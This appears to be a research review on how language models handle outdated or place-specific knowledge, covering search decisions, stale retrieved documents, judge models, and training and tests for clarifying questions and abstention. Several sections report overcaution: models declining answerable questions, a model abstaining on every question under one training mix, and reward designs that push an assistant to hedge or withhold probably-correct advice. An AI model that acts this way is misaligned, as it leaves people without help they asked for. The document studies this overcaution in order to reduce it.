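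A wrong or overly broad norm on the list can pass straight into the answer, because the list doesn't show how certain each norm is. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the list can present a country as culturally uniform or a common practice as an obligation. If the user hasn't named a place, the model that writes the list also has to guess the place.

### Does the model decide to search?

When a rule has changed since the training cutoff, a model can find the new one through search, but it must first decide to search. A country name or a list of norms cannot supply the new rule.

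Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when models choose to search. They used 200 questions about facts from news articles published in November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 general knowledge questions. Some of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". The table shows how often three models searched.

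| Model | General knowledge | News with a time cue | News without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small often chose "not enough information" instead of searching, even though 38 of its 39 searches on news questions led to the right answer. A model may therefore express doubt without acting on it. The comparison between models is imperfect because Mistral and Grok had instructions to search only for current or obscure information and GPT-5 mini did not.

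Stating a date may help most by prompting the assistant to search, as when a user asks about tipping "in 2026". In earlier tests, naming a year barely improved answers about attitudes and often failed to change the year implied by a model's grammar. The evidence that a date prompts searching is indirect, since the researchers did not ask the same question with and without a cue.

Models would probably search less often when asked about customs than these rates suggest. The news in question was missing from the models' training data, which left a gap they could detect, whereas a model that learned an old tipping rule already has an answer.

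Models also differ widely in how readily they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. When a model searched, they also collected its answer to the same prompt with search switched off. Another model scored the answers' factual accuracy out of 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
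|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 584 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Each row covers a different set of prompts, so the scores can't be used to rank the models, but they show that searching more often doesn't guarantee better answers. Companies' instructions about when to search explain only part of the variation in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3.

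Answers scored higher, at 3.9 to 4.4, on prompts where models chose not to search. Models therefore seem fairly good at recognising questions they can answer from memory. But the researchers did not make them search on those prompts, so it is unclear how many answers a search would have improved.

### When a search finds an outdated page

Search can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They selected questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt.

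In medicine, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even though it was labelled with its year. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, which was highly accurate without documents. Models can use retrieved evidence, since they followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, but they often fail to judge whether it still applies.

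To test whether dates help, the researchers took 50 of the cases and changed only the date for which the model had to answer, so that the guidance was either still valid or already out of date. The dates alone made little difference. When the researchers stated explicitly when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. A tenancy guide marked "valid until 31 December 2024" is therefore much more useful to a model than one marked "2023".

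Developers can also rank newer documents higher before the model sees them. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. The date filter that Prior and colleagues applied to German statutes worked well because the system had the dates when each version was in force. Few web pages give such dates.

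Search can return a recent page about the wrong place. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70%. In many of the best models' remaining errors, the search had found the necessary evidence, but conflicting pages misled the model.

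The researchers then gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents. It answered 71% of the questions correctly when the set contained only the right evidence and 65% when outdated pages were mixed in. Accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers also added pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. Many of these pages were newer than the right one, so preferring the newest page would not have helped. A new American guide to tipping could mislead a traveller in Copenhagen in the same way.

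These failures affect the earlier estimate of when a search is worthwhile. That calculation assumed that a search corrects 80% of stale answers and never spoils a right one. Suppose that it also overturns 5% of right answers, as it would if one search in six returned only an outdated page and the model followed that page 30% of the time. With the same costs as before (10 for an error and 0.5 for a search), searching is worthwhile when:

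0.8 × P(stale) × 10 > 0.5 + 0.05 × (1 − P(stale)) × 10

Searching is then worthwhile only if P(stale) exceeds about 12%, compared with 6% before. For a rule that changes once a decade, P(stale) would reach that threshold after about 15 months instead of eight. Better judgement about sources would therefore make searching worthwhile sooner.

### Can a second model catch outdated sources?

Some systems use a second model, called a judge, to check an answer's sources before the user sees the answer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four judges on answers that cited one of 48 internet technical standards after a newer one had replaced it. The judges had the titles, dates and summaries of both documents.

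The judges recognised 31 to 46 of the 48 replaced standards from these texts alone. When the researchers added a correct record of replacements, every judge recognised 47 or 48. The record also reduced false alarms about older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. But a simple lookup in the record would have caught every replaced standard without a judge.

Real records often have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the entries. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

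| Judge | Texts alone | Record line reads "in force" | Record line reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An incomplete record was worse than none. Gemini recognised nearly every replaced standard from the texts, but missed almost all of them when the record listed the old standard as still in force. Even the true statement that no replacement was recorded greatly reduced how many it caught. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries, although some entries were deleted both times.

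A warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. Shah and colleagues suggest that these judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. A list of recent legal changes could have the same effect on an assistant, which might treat a law missing from the list as safe to quote. Developers should say how complete the list is and test whether the model takes that into account.

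### Customs without an official page

No authority sets the rules of etiquette, so an assistant usually can't look up when a custom stopped applying or find a complete record of customs that have been replaced. It has to compare weaker evidence, such as a dated survey, a local guide and recent posts by residents.

None of these search studies focuses on manners. The closest evidence is about slang, where web search greatly improved models' definitions of new Korean words. But an assistant can search for a new word directly, while a changed custom often has no name to search for. If a guest who has always brought wine to dinner in a certain country asks which wine to bring, a search for good wines won't reveal that hosts there now prefer something else. The assistant would have to question the custom itself and search for what guests in that country bring today.

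## How can models be trained to express doubt and ask for missing context?

No published method appears to train a model to notice when its knowledge of customs, slang or law is out of date or local, but researchers have trained parts of this skill separately. Training can teach a model to ask for details only when the user has left them out. Training a model to express doubt is less reliable, because the model often fails to do so on new kinds of questions or expresses doubt about questions it could have answered.

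### Learning to ask for missing details

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) created VagueBench, a test of whether models ask about incomplete requests. They started with over 100,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that contained everything needed for a good answer. They made two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request was to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version omits the word "summarise", which leaves the goal unclear. The second also omits the format and topic, leaving only "Help me work on this article".

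The researchers removed the details themselves, so they know exactly what is missing. Another model plays the user. It has the complete request but reveals a detail only when the tested model asks about it.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a clarifying question in response to fewer than 11% of the incomplete requests, and larger models were not consistently better. The test counts every other response as a failure, even one that states its assumption or covers the most likely possibilities, so the failure rate overstates how often users would get a bad answer.

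The researchers then tried to make Qwen3.5-27B ask more often. The table shows how often each version asked a question.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal removed | Goal and details removed | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 38% | 47% | 43% |
| Trained on good example conversations | 82% | 86% | 6% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88% | 91% | 5% |

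When given only an instruction, the model asked questions about complete requests almost as often as about vague ones. Both kinds of training taught it to tell the two apart.

DialogGRPO, the researchers' own method, uses reinforcement learning and works as follows:

1. At each point in a practice conversation, a separate model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions.
2. The simulated user answers each question, and the system records which hidden details the answer reveals.
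3. Conversations that have uncovered the same details merge, which produces a map of possible conversations.
4. Each question earns a reward for what it reveals now and for how well the conversations that follow it turn out.
5. Training favours the questions that earned more than the others at the same point.

In symbols, a question that reveals n new details earns:

reward = α × min(n, limit) + average of (quality of the final answer − λ × number of further questions)

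Here α is the value of a detail and λ is the cost of a turn. A question that reveals nothing earns the average future value at that point minus λ. Suppose a user asks, "Can I object to my landlord's notice by email?" and the hidden details are the country and the date. With invented values of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, three questions might score:

| Question | Details revealed | Future value | Reward |
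|---|---|---|---|
| Which country are you in, and when did you get the notice? | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Which country are you in? | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about moving? | 0 | 0.75 (average) | 0.70 |

The average reward is 0.83, so training favours the first question. When Zhang and colleagues removed the future value from the reward, the model's final answers covered less of what users wanted. Without the immediate reward, the model got fewer details from each question.

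Most of the improvement came from training on the highest-scoring conversations, which raised the asking rate to over 80%. DialogGRPO's comparison of questions then added about six percentage points. Zhang and colleagues regard their gains as a likely upper bound because the simulated user answered every relevant question cooperatively.

The main results don't separate missing places and dates from other missing details, such as a budget or a format. The skill of asking for missing details may also transfer poorly. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with several valid readings, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16% of the ambiguous questions and a trained Gemma model did so on 34%, up from 1% for each. A developer who wants a model to ask about countries and dates will probably need training examples that leave them out.

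### Earlier work on asking questions

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used writing tasks based on templates from 266 professionals. The researchers hid the recommended procedure and the required format from a model, which could ask a simulated expert up to five questions. A question scored 1 if the expert needed a hidden sentence to answer it and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o wrote all the final drafts, so differences in their quality came from the questions.

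Drafts based on Qwen 2.5 7B's questions met 50% of the requirements on average before training and 65% after. Supervised training on invented conversations lowered the score to 46%. Supervised training probably worked better for Zhang and colleagues because they selected conversations in which the questions had been shown to help.

Every task in the 2025 study had hidden information, and the only penalty for a useless question was losing one of the model's five turns, so the model couldn't learn from the reward when not to ask. STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for teaching models to ask clarifying questions, also covered open-ended requests. Zhang and colleagues say that it did not use real users' queries and that it gave feedback on whole conversations rather than single questions.

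### Learning to decline questions about time

Some questions about a particular time have no valid answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The correct reply was "No Answer", but GPT-4o named a husband.

They trained small models on TimeQA, which pairs questions about particular dates with long documents. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first learned from worked examples by a stronger model, and the researchers kept only examples that reached the right answer. Reinforcement learning then used these rewards, plus a small bonus for correct formatting:

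| | The question has an answer | The question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 0 to 2, depending on accuracy | 0 |
| Model abstains | 0 | 1 |

The trained model matched the expected answer exactly on 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o. On the easier set, it recognised more unanswerable questions than a model given only supervised training. On the harder set, it rarely abstained and answered more of the unanswerable questions.

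The mix of training questions strongly affected how often the model abstained. When 12.4% of the easier questions had no answer, it rarely abstained. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, it abstained every time.

The reward helps explain this. Suppose a model can't tell which questions lack an answer, and it earns r on average when it attempts one that has an answer. If a share u of questions has no answer, always answering earns (1 − u) × r and always abstaining earns u. When u is 12.4%, answering is better if r exceeds 0.14. When u is 50%, r would have to exceed 1, so a weak model can do best by never answering. The reward also scores a wrong answer the same as a needless abstention, although a wrong answer about the law can do far more harm.

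The caution did not carry over to other subjects. On SQuAD, a general reading test, the original model abstained far too often. It correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions but also declined 1,047 that had answers. After reinforcement learning on the easier time questions, it almost never abstained, declining only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones.

In TimeQA, a model can detect a missing answer by reading the document. A person asking about tipping supplies no document, and the model may clearly recall an old figure. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is therefore only indirect evidence about outdated knowledge.

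### Does learned doubt adjust to the stakes?

An assistant should need more confidence to answer a question about eviction than one about a dinner toast. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models can follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on general knowledge questions, with instructions to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold, which was either 50% or 90%.

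A model that followed the rule would answer fewer questions as the required confidence rose. The trained model instead went from answering 17% of questions at a 30% requirement to 31% at 50%, then dropped to 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%. A version trained on four levels did answer fewer questions as the requirement rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

Both versions became less cautious when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words," answering about 93% of the questions at the 75% requirement. If this happened in an assistant, someone who wanted a quick answer about tenancy law would get a less careful one. A Qwen model with the same training did better at the 75% level, which it hadn't been trained on, so the method doesn't always fail.

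A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training the answering model itself, using Qwen3-14B. On one set of trivia questions, a filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The trained selector showed answers to 31%, with an error rate of 14.5%. Training the answering model gave no consistent improvement.

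On a second set of questions, the selector did better than the original filter but still scored worse than a system that never answered. It had learned from the first set which answers to trust. A selector trained on trivia may likewise do poorly at judging advice about funerals.

A prompt can get a model to express doubt without further training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state their confidence and follow principles of honesty. It also told them that a right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got about 36% of those wrong. Without the extra instructions, it answered 97% and got 53% wrong. When the prompt only told models to say "I don't know" if unsure, Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing. Developers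 should compare a trained model with a well-designed prompt before concluding that the training helped.

### Training on culture

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, whose title is short for "Culturally Self-Aware Language Models", describe a system with four stages:

1. It separates a text's task from its explicit cultural content, such as idioms and honorifics, and its implicit signals, such as tone and formality.
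2. It learns to place similar texts from the same culture close together and texts from different cultures further apart.
3. It combines the explicit and implicit signals into an internal representation of the culture. Specialised components handle context, relationships between people, and norms.
4. It writes itself a prompt based on that representation and answers. It then infers a culture from its answer and revises the answer if the two representations differ too much.

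CALM scored 89 out of 100 at judging whether statements about cultures were true, compared with 93 for GPT-4, but it was more accurate at recognising hate speech across five countries (84% against 78%). The other two tests covered stereotypes and the values expressed in different languages. Removing the fourth stage, the self-check, lowered CALM's score on cultural statements from 89 to 85, so that stage appears to help.

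None of these tests let the model ask a question, abstain or state its confidence, so they provide no evidence that it can recognize the limits of its knowledge. CALM's self-check compares an answer with the model's own representation of the culture. If CALM misclassified a user in Copenhagen as American, advice to tip 20% could pass the check because it would match that representation.

*CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training the whole skill. At each turn, the model chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or use a tool, such as a search for local norms or taboos. It keeps a memory that separates what the user has confirmed from what the model has inferred, with a confidence estimate for each inference. Training rewards the model for making the right choice, asking good questions and updating its memory correctly, and penalizes it for needless tool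 use and unsupported claims.

The researchers trained three small models on 3,166 examples from short conversations, then tested them on conversations of up to 20 turns. Llama 3.1 8B respected the relevant cultural requirements 75% of the time, up from 58% before training. Qwen3 8B improved from 67% to 74%.

These scores measure whether a model keeps following a cultural requirement, not whether it asks at the right moment which country the user means. Zheng and colleagues use "cultural drift" to mean a model losing track of such a requirement during a conversation. Their training does not address customs that have changed since the model's cutoff.

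*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* also trained a model to write questions, using ones people in Brazil, Britain and the Philippines had posted online. This teaches a model what people in a country are curious about, which is different from teaching it to find out where a user lives.

### Training on pairs of questions

Training on pairs of questions could combine these methods. One question in each pair would contain everything the model needs, and the other would lack the place or date. The model would have to answer the first and respond suitably to the second.

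Researchers already have ways to make such pairs. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a language model to remove one critical fact, such as a time or place, and to write the question that would recover it. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) removes the country from questions about everyday culture. Mor-Lan and colleagues had contributors to their test write questions that name no place but whose answers vary by place. A developer could add the missing places to make the complete version of each question.

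The following pair and its rewards are an illustration, not a published experiment:

- **Complete:** "I rent a flat in Munich. On 20 February 2025 I emailed my landlord to object to a notice to leave. Is an email enough?"
- **Place removed:** "I rent a flat. On 20 February 2025 I emailed my landlord to object to a notice to leave. Is an email enough?"

German law has accepted an email since 1 January 2025, so the answer to the complete question is yes. For the incomplete version, a simulated user would live either in Munich or in a country that requires a signed letter. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A useful question loses 0.2, and asking for something the user has already said loses 0.6.

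| Model's response | Complete | Place removed, user in Munich | Place removed, user elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, an email is enough." | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| "In Germany, an email is enough." | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Asks for the country, then answers correctly | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "It depends on local law." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.6 is based on the assumption that four in five users elsewhere would notice that the answer was about Germany. If 70% of users live in Germany, the four responses to the incomplete question average −0.2, 0.52, 0.8 and 0, so the model should ask. If clues make Germany 95% likely, the answer that names Germany averages 0.92, which is better than the 0.8 for asking. In real training, the penalties should depend on the stakes.

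The higher penalty for needless questions gives the model a stronger incentive to learn when to ask. If every question had a penalty of 0.2, a model that always asked would score 0.8 on both halves of the pair, and a model that asked only when necessary would do only slightly better, averaging 0.9. With the higher penalty, always asking averages only 0.6.

If the date were missing instead of the place, the model could give both relevant versions of the German rule and say when it changed. This answer is useful regardless of when the user sent the email, so the reward should treat asking for the date as unnecessary.

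Reinforcement learning alone might never teach the model to ask, because it works by comparing several replies to the same prompt, and few of those replies would be questions. The original Qwen3.5-27B asked only 1.6% of the time on requests with no clear goal. At that rate, only about 12% of groups of eight replies would include a question. In the other groups, the model could learn only which country is the best guess, which would strengthen its default. Terven and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a model can't learn the downside of answering if every sampled reply is an answer. The model would therefore need supervised training on examples of good questions first.

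The model could also learn to ask for context whenever a question is short, because incomplete questions are usually shorter. To prevent this, the training data should include some questions that are missing only an irrelevant detail, such as the number of rooms in the flat, and others that have the same answer nearly everywhere. The model should answer both kinds without asking for more context.

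### How a model can learn to hedge everything

A model can avoid penalties by adding "customs vary" to every answer or by sending every user to a lawyer. Such hedging can look like cultural sensitivity, but it leaves people without the advice they asked for. The question with complete context in each pair discourages hedging, because a vague reply to it scores 0 and a direct answer scores 1.

Too large a penalty for mistakes can teach a model to withhold advice that is probably right. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −w and a vague reply earns 0, answering scores better on average than a vague reply only when the model's chance of being right exceeds w / (1 + w). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 91% for a penalty of 10. A developer who set the penalty at 10 for every subject would teach the model to withhold advice about table manners even when it had an 85% chance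 of being right.

A grading model that gives extra credit for mentioning cultural differences may also train the assistant to mention them when the user has named the country and the custom is clear. The grader should reward a warning only if it would change what the user does. For example, a traveller in Denmark who reads "this is the American custom" knows not to follow it, but can't act on "tipping customs vary".

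### Labels that go out of date

Training examples can become outdated. If Germany changes the law for new cases, the answer to "Can a tenant in Munich object by email?" could become wrong, but the answer to the complete question will stay correct because that question includes the date of the email. Each label should therefore record the place and date it applies to, its source and when someone last checked it.

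The need to ask can also change. If several countries adopted the same rule, the model might no longer need to ask which one the user lived in. If the rules later diverged, a model trained on examples from when they matched would answer without asking for the country, even though the answer now depended on it.

Labels used to train a model when to doubt its memory also depend on that model's cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) labels a fact as changed if its answer at the model's cutoff differs from the answer in a later snapshot of a public database. If a football club replaced its coach in 2023, a model with a 2022 cutoff should check who the coach is, while a model with a 2024 cutoff may already know. Reusing the first model's labels would train the second to doubt facts it knows and to trust facts that have changed since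 the snapshot.

Developers could make new labels for each model or use signals inside the model. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to detect facts that had changed after their cutoffs. The facts concerned heads of government, sports coaches, and the chairs and owners of organisations. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier scored the changed one higher 80% to 93% of the time. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness did little better than chance, so training a model to report its ordinary uncertainty might not reveal stale knowledge.

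The models can't have learned about changes that came after their training text, so the signal probably reflects how likely each fact was to change. In a simulation where only 20% of facts could be checked, the classifier found 63% of the stale ones, compared with 49% for a method based on how changeable the facts were. A developer could reward a model for searching when this signal is strong, but the classifier also learned from dated labels and would need new tests on later changes. No one appears to have tested it on customs.

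Changing the dates in training text is unlikely to solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text with shifted years, but the year implied by the model's grammar moved only when the new year was close to the original. Even a successful shift would not teach the model which customs had changed.

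## How can this ability be measured?

A good test gives a model several versions of the same question, with the place or date stated, changed or removed, and checks whether its answers and confidence change as they should. Tests of cultural facts can't measure this, because they usually supply the context that real users leave out. No published test appears to measure the whole ability, although researchers have built most of the parts such a test needs. The answer key also needs to include dates and places and allow for disagreement, or the test can mark correct answers as wrong.

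### Why a test of facts is not enough

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions about customs correctly. For the other 30, one responds "I'm not sure" and the other gives made-up answers. A test that counts only right answers gives both models 70%, although the first is much safer to ask.

A model can also have the right knowledge but fail to use it when someone else makes a mistake. Liang and colleagues had 21 models label norms as universal or specific to a culture. They then showed the models plausible statements that got a norm's scope wrong and asked whether each was accurate. How well a model labelled norms was almost unrelated to how well it handled the statements (a correlation of 0.09). Three Llama models mislabelled at most 0.5% of the universal norms, but when a statement presented a universal norm as local, they accepted or added to the mistake 71% to 74% of the time.

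The models mishandled 41% to 71% of statements that attributed a custom to a neighbouring country, but only 2% to 17% of those that presented a local custom as universal. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and graded the replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but judges from two other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap with incomplete questions, such as "Who was the president?", which names no year. When they asked ten older models whether such questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of them. When they asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered, and even those most likely to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. But many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates partly reflected a habit of answering "ambiguous".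 A test of awareness therefore needs clear questions as well as incomplete ones.

### The octopus and the newcomers

In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that researchers should test how a system copes with a culture it doesn't know. They extend a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020). A storm separates two pairs of friends, stranding one member of each pair on each of two islands, and the friends chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns the patterns in each pair's messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of the people on one island.

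Then another shipwreck strands a third pair, whose shared past is different. The newcomer on one island asks to talk to a friend on the other. The octopus has four options, each of which resembles something an AI system might do:

| What the octopus does | Equivalent in an AI system | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the friend isn't there | Refuses people from unfamiliar cultures | Denies them a service |
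| Replies as it would to the pairs it knows | Applies its default culture | Gives answers that make no sense to the newcomer |
| Stops at fixed intervals to listen and learn | Retrains on new cultural data | Misses whoever arrives between sessions |
| Notices the new pattern and learns while keeping the conversation going | Recognises an unfamiliar culture and learns about it | Requires abilities that tests of facts don't measure |

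Saha, Pandey and Choudhury favour the fourth option. People belong to many overlapping groups, and customs keep changing, so no collection of facts can cover every culture. They borrow three abilities from Farzad Sharifian's (2013) account of intercultural communication: variation awareness, explication and negotiation. Explication means saying what one understands and what one doesn't. Negotiation means learning the missing part from the other person, ideally with few questions.

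The comparison with the octopus is flawed because the octopus wants to hide its ignorance, while an assistant should admit its own. An assistant can learn a custom from the user only if the user knows it, and a traveller often doesn't, so the assistant still needs facts or a way to look them up. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a different approach, dividing cultural ability into awareness, sensitivity and competence, each with its own observable behaviour.

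### Measuring variation awareness

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury propose a measure for the first of the three abilities. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If a question has several possible answers and answer i has probability p(i), the entropy in bits is:

H = −[p(1) × log₂ p(1) + p(2) × log₂ p(2) + ...]

People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries and on the left in the rest. If a question about driving names no country, the entropy is therefore:

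H = −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92 bits

The maximum for two answers is 1 bit, when both are equally likely. Once the question names Kenya, only "left" is possible and the entropy is zero. A model that knows driving rules vary should likewise be uncertain when no country is named and become more certain when one is. The simplified measure is the average drop in entropy across the countries tested:

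Δ = average over countries c of [H(no country named) − H(c named)]

The full version makes the same comparison for every possible group of countries, such as East Africa, but the number of groups quickly becomes unmanageable. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury look mainly at whether the drop is positive. Requiring the model's uncertainty to match the true figure exactly would in effect test whether the model knew every country's rule.

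Two invented models show what the measure adds to a test of facts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 60% right (0.97 bits) | 98% right (0.14 bits) |
| United States named | 95% right (0.29 bits) | 99% right (0.08 bits) |
| Kenya named | 95% left (0.29 bits) | 70% left (0.88 bits) |
| Average drop | 0.68 | −0.34 |

Both models favour the right answer for each country, so they would get full marks on a test of facts. But Model B is nearly certain when the question names no country and less certain when it names Kenya, which shows that the model treats the American rule as general.

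### A trial on 25 questions

To demonstrate the measure, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They wrote 25 questions on topics like driving, tipping and funeral clothes, and asked each question once for each of five countries and once with no country named. They calculated the entropy from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

| | China | India | Iran | Kenya | United States |
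|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy fell, as expected | 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Average drop | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers | 44% | 44% | 44% | 48% | 36% |

For every country, naming it reduced the model's uncertainty on fewer than half of the questions. Accuracy was a poor guide to awareness, since the model answered equally well for China, India and Iran, but naming Iran usually made the model less certain.

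This is a demonstration rather than strong evidence about assistants in general. The drop varied so much between questions that most of the averages can't be distinguished from zero. The method assumes that the model's next word will be the answer, and common words may get high probabilities just because they are common. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, but researchers without it could ask the same question many times and count the answers.

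The measure also has gaps that a larger trial would not fix. A model gets a high score if it becomes certain of the wrong side of the road when the question names Kenya. When the question names no country, a model that gives both sides equal probability because it knows nothing about driving looks the same as one that knows the rules differ. The measure also does not cover what a model tells the user. Δ therefore works best alongside tests of accuracy and behaviour.

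### Matched prompts

A fuller test would start with a question whose answer is known for a particular place and date, then change one detail at a time. The German tenancy rule about objecting to a notice by email is a convenient example, because the answer depends on both:

| Version | Place | Date of the email | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Munich | 20 February 2025 | Yes, an email is enough |
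| Date changed | Munich | 20 December 2024 | No, the law required a signed letter |
| Place changed | A country that requires a signed letter | 20 February 2025 | No |
| Place removed | Not given | 20 February 2025 | Ask for the country, or name the one assumed |
| Date removed | Munich | Not given | Give both rules and the date of the change |
| Irrelevant detail removed | Munich | 20 February 2025 | Yes, without asking for more |

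Comparing the versions helps to distinguish knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it has but doesn't use. It also shows whether a model considers the date, because a model that does would not answer "yes" for both dates in Munich.

Miao and colleagues wrote outlines of conversations and made versions of each with clues to different countries, keeping most other details the same. People who had lived in those countries then answered as they thought the chatbot should, and chose the right unit of measurement more than 85% of the time. This check matters because it would be unfair to mark a model down for missing a clue that people also miss.

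Small changes of wording can affect a model's answers too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of survey questions, found that changing only the tone of a prompt could shift a model's position on a map of cultural values by about the distance between real countries. Each version of a question therefore needs several wordings, and removing the place matters only if it changes the answers more than rephrasing does.

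### The wrong-default rate

The wrong-default rate is the share of questions with no place specified for which a model gives a rule that is wrong for the user without mentioning where the rule comes from. It should include only questions that the model can answer correctly when the place is given, because other errors may reflect missing knowledge.

This differs from measuring which country a model favours, which shows the model's default but not how often that default would mislead someone. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), for example, found that when prompts didn't specify a culture, 33% of responses most resembled those for the United States and 27% those for the United Kingdom.

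The wrong-default rate depends on who the simulated users are. Suppose a model always assumes, without saying so, that the user is in the United States, and each country has a different rule. If 70% of the simulated users are American, the rate is 30%. If the users are spread evenly over 20 countries, including the United States, the rate is 95%. Researchers should therefore publish a rate for each country, because an overall rate based mostly on American users can be low even when the model does badly for everyone else.

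### Why always asking and never asking must both fail

A test could have 50 questions that leave out the place and 50 that are complete. The assistant should ask which place is meant in the first group and answer the second group without asking.

| Strategy | Asks when place is missing | Asks when question is complete | Right choices out of 100 | Asking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 | 0 |
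| Never ask | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ask at random half the time | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ask selectively | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 92 | 0.84 |

The asking score is the share of incomplete questions on which the model asks for the missing place, minus the share of complete questions on which it asks anyway. The score is zero for any model that asks equally often whether or not the place is missing. The number of right choices is less reliable because it depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 questions lacked a place, a model that always asked would make 90 right choices. VagueBench includes complete requests for this reason.

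In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) report the two rates needed for this score. They gave a set of vague and clear tasks to several models, including a small Qwen model they had trained to ask about missing details.

| Model | Asked on vague tasks | Asked on clear tasks | Asking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 0% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 0% | 0.18 |
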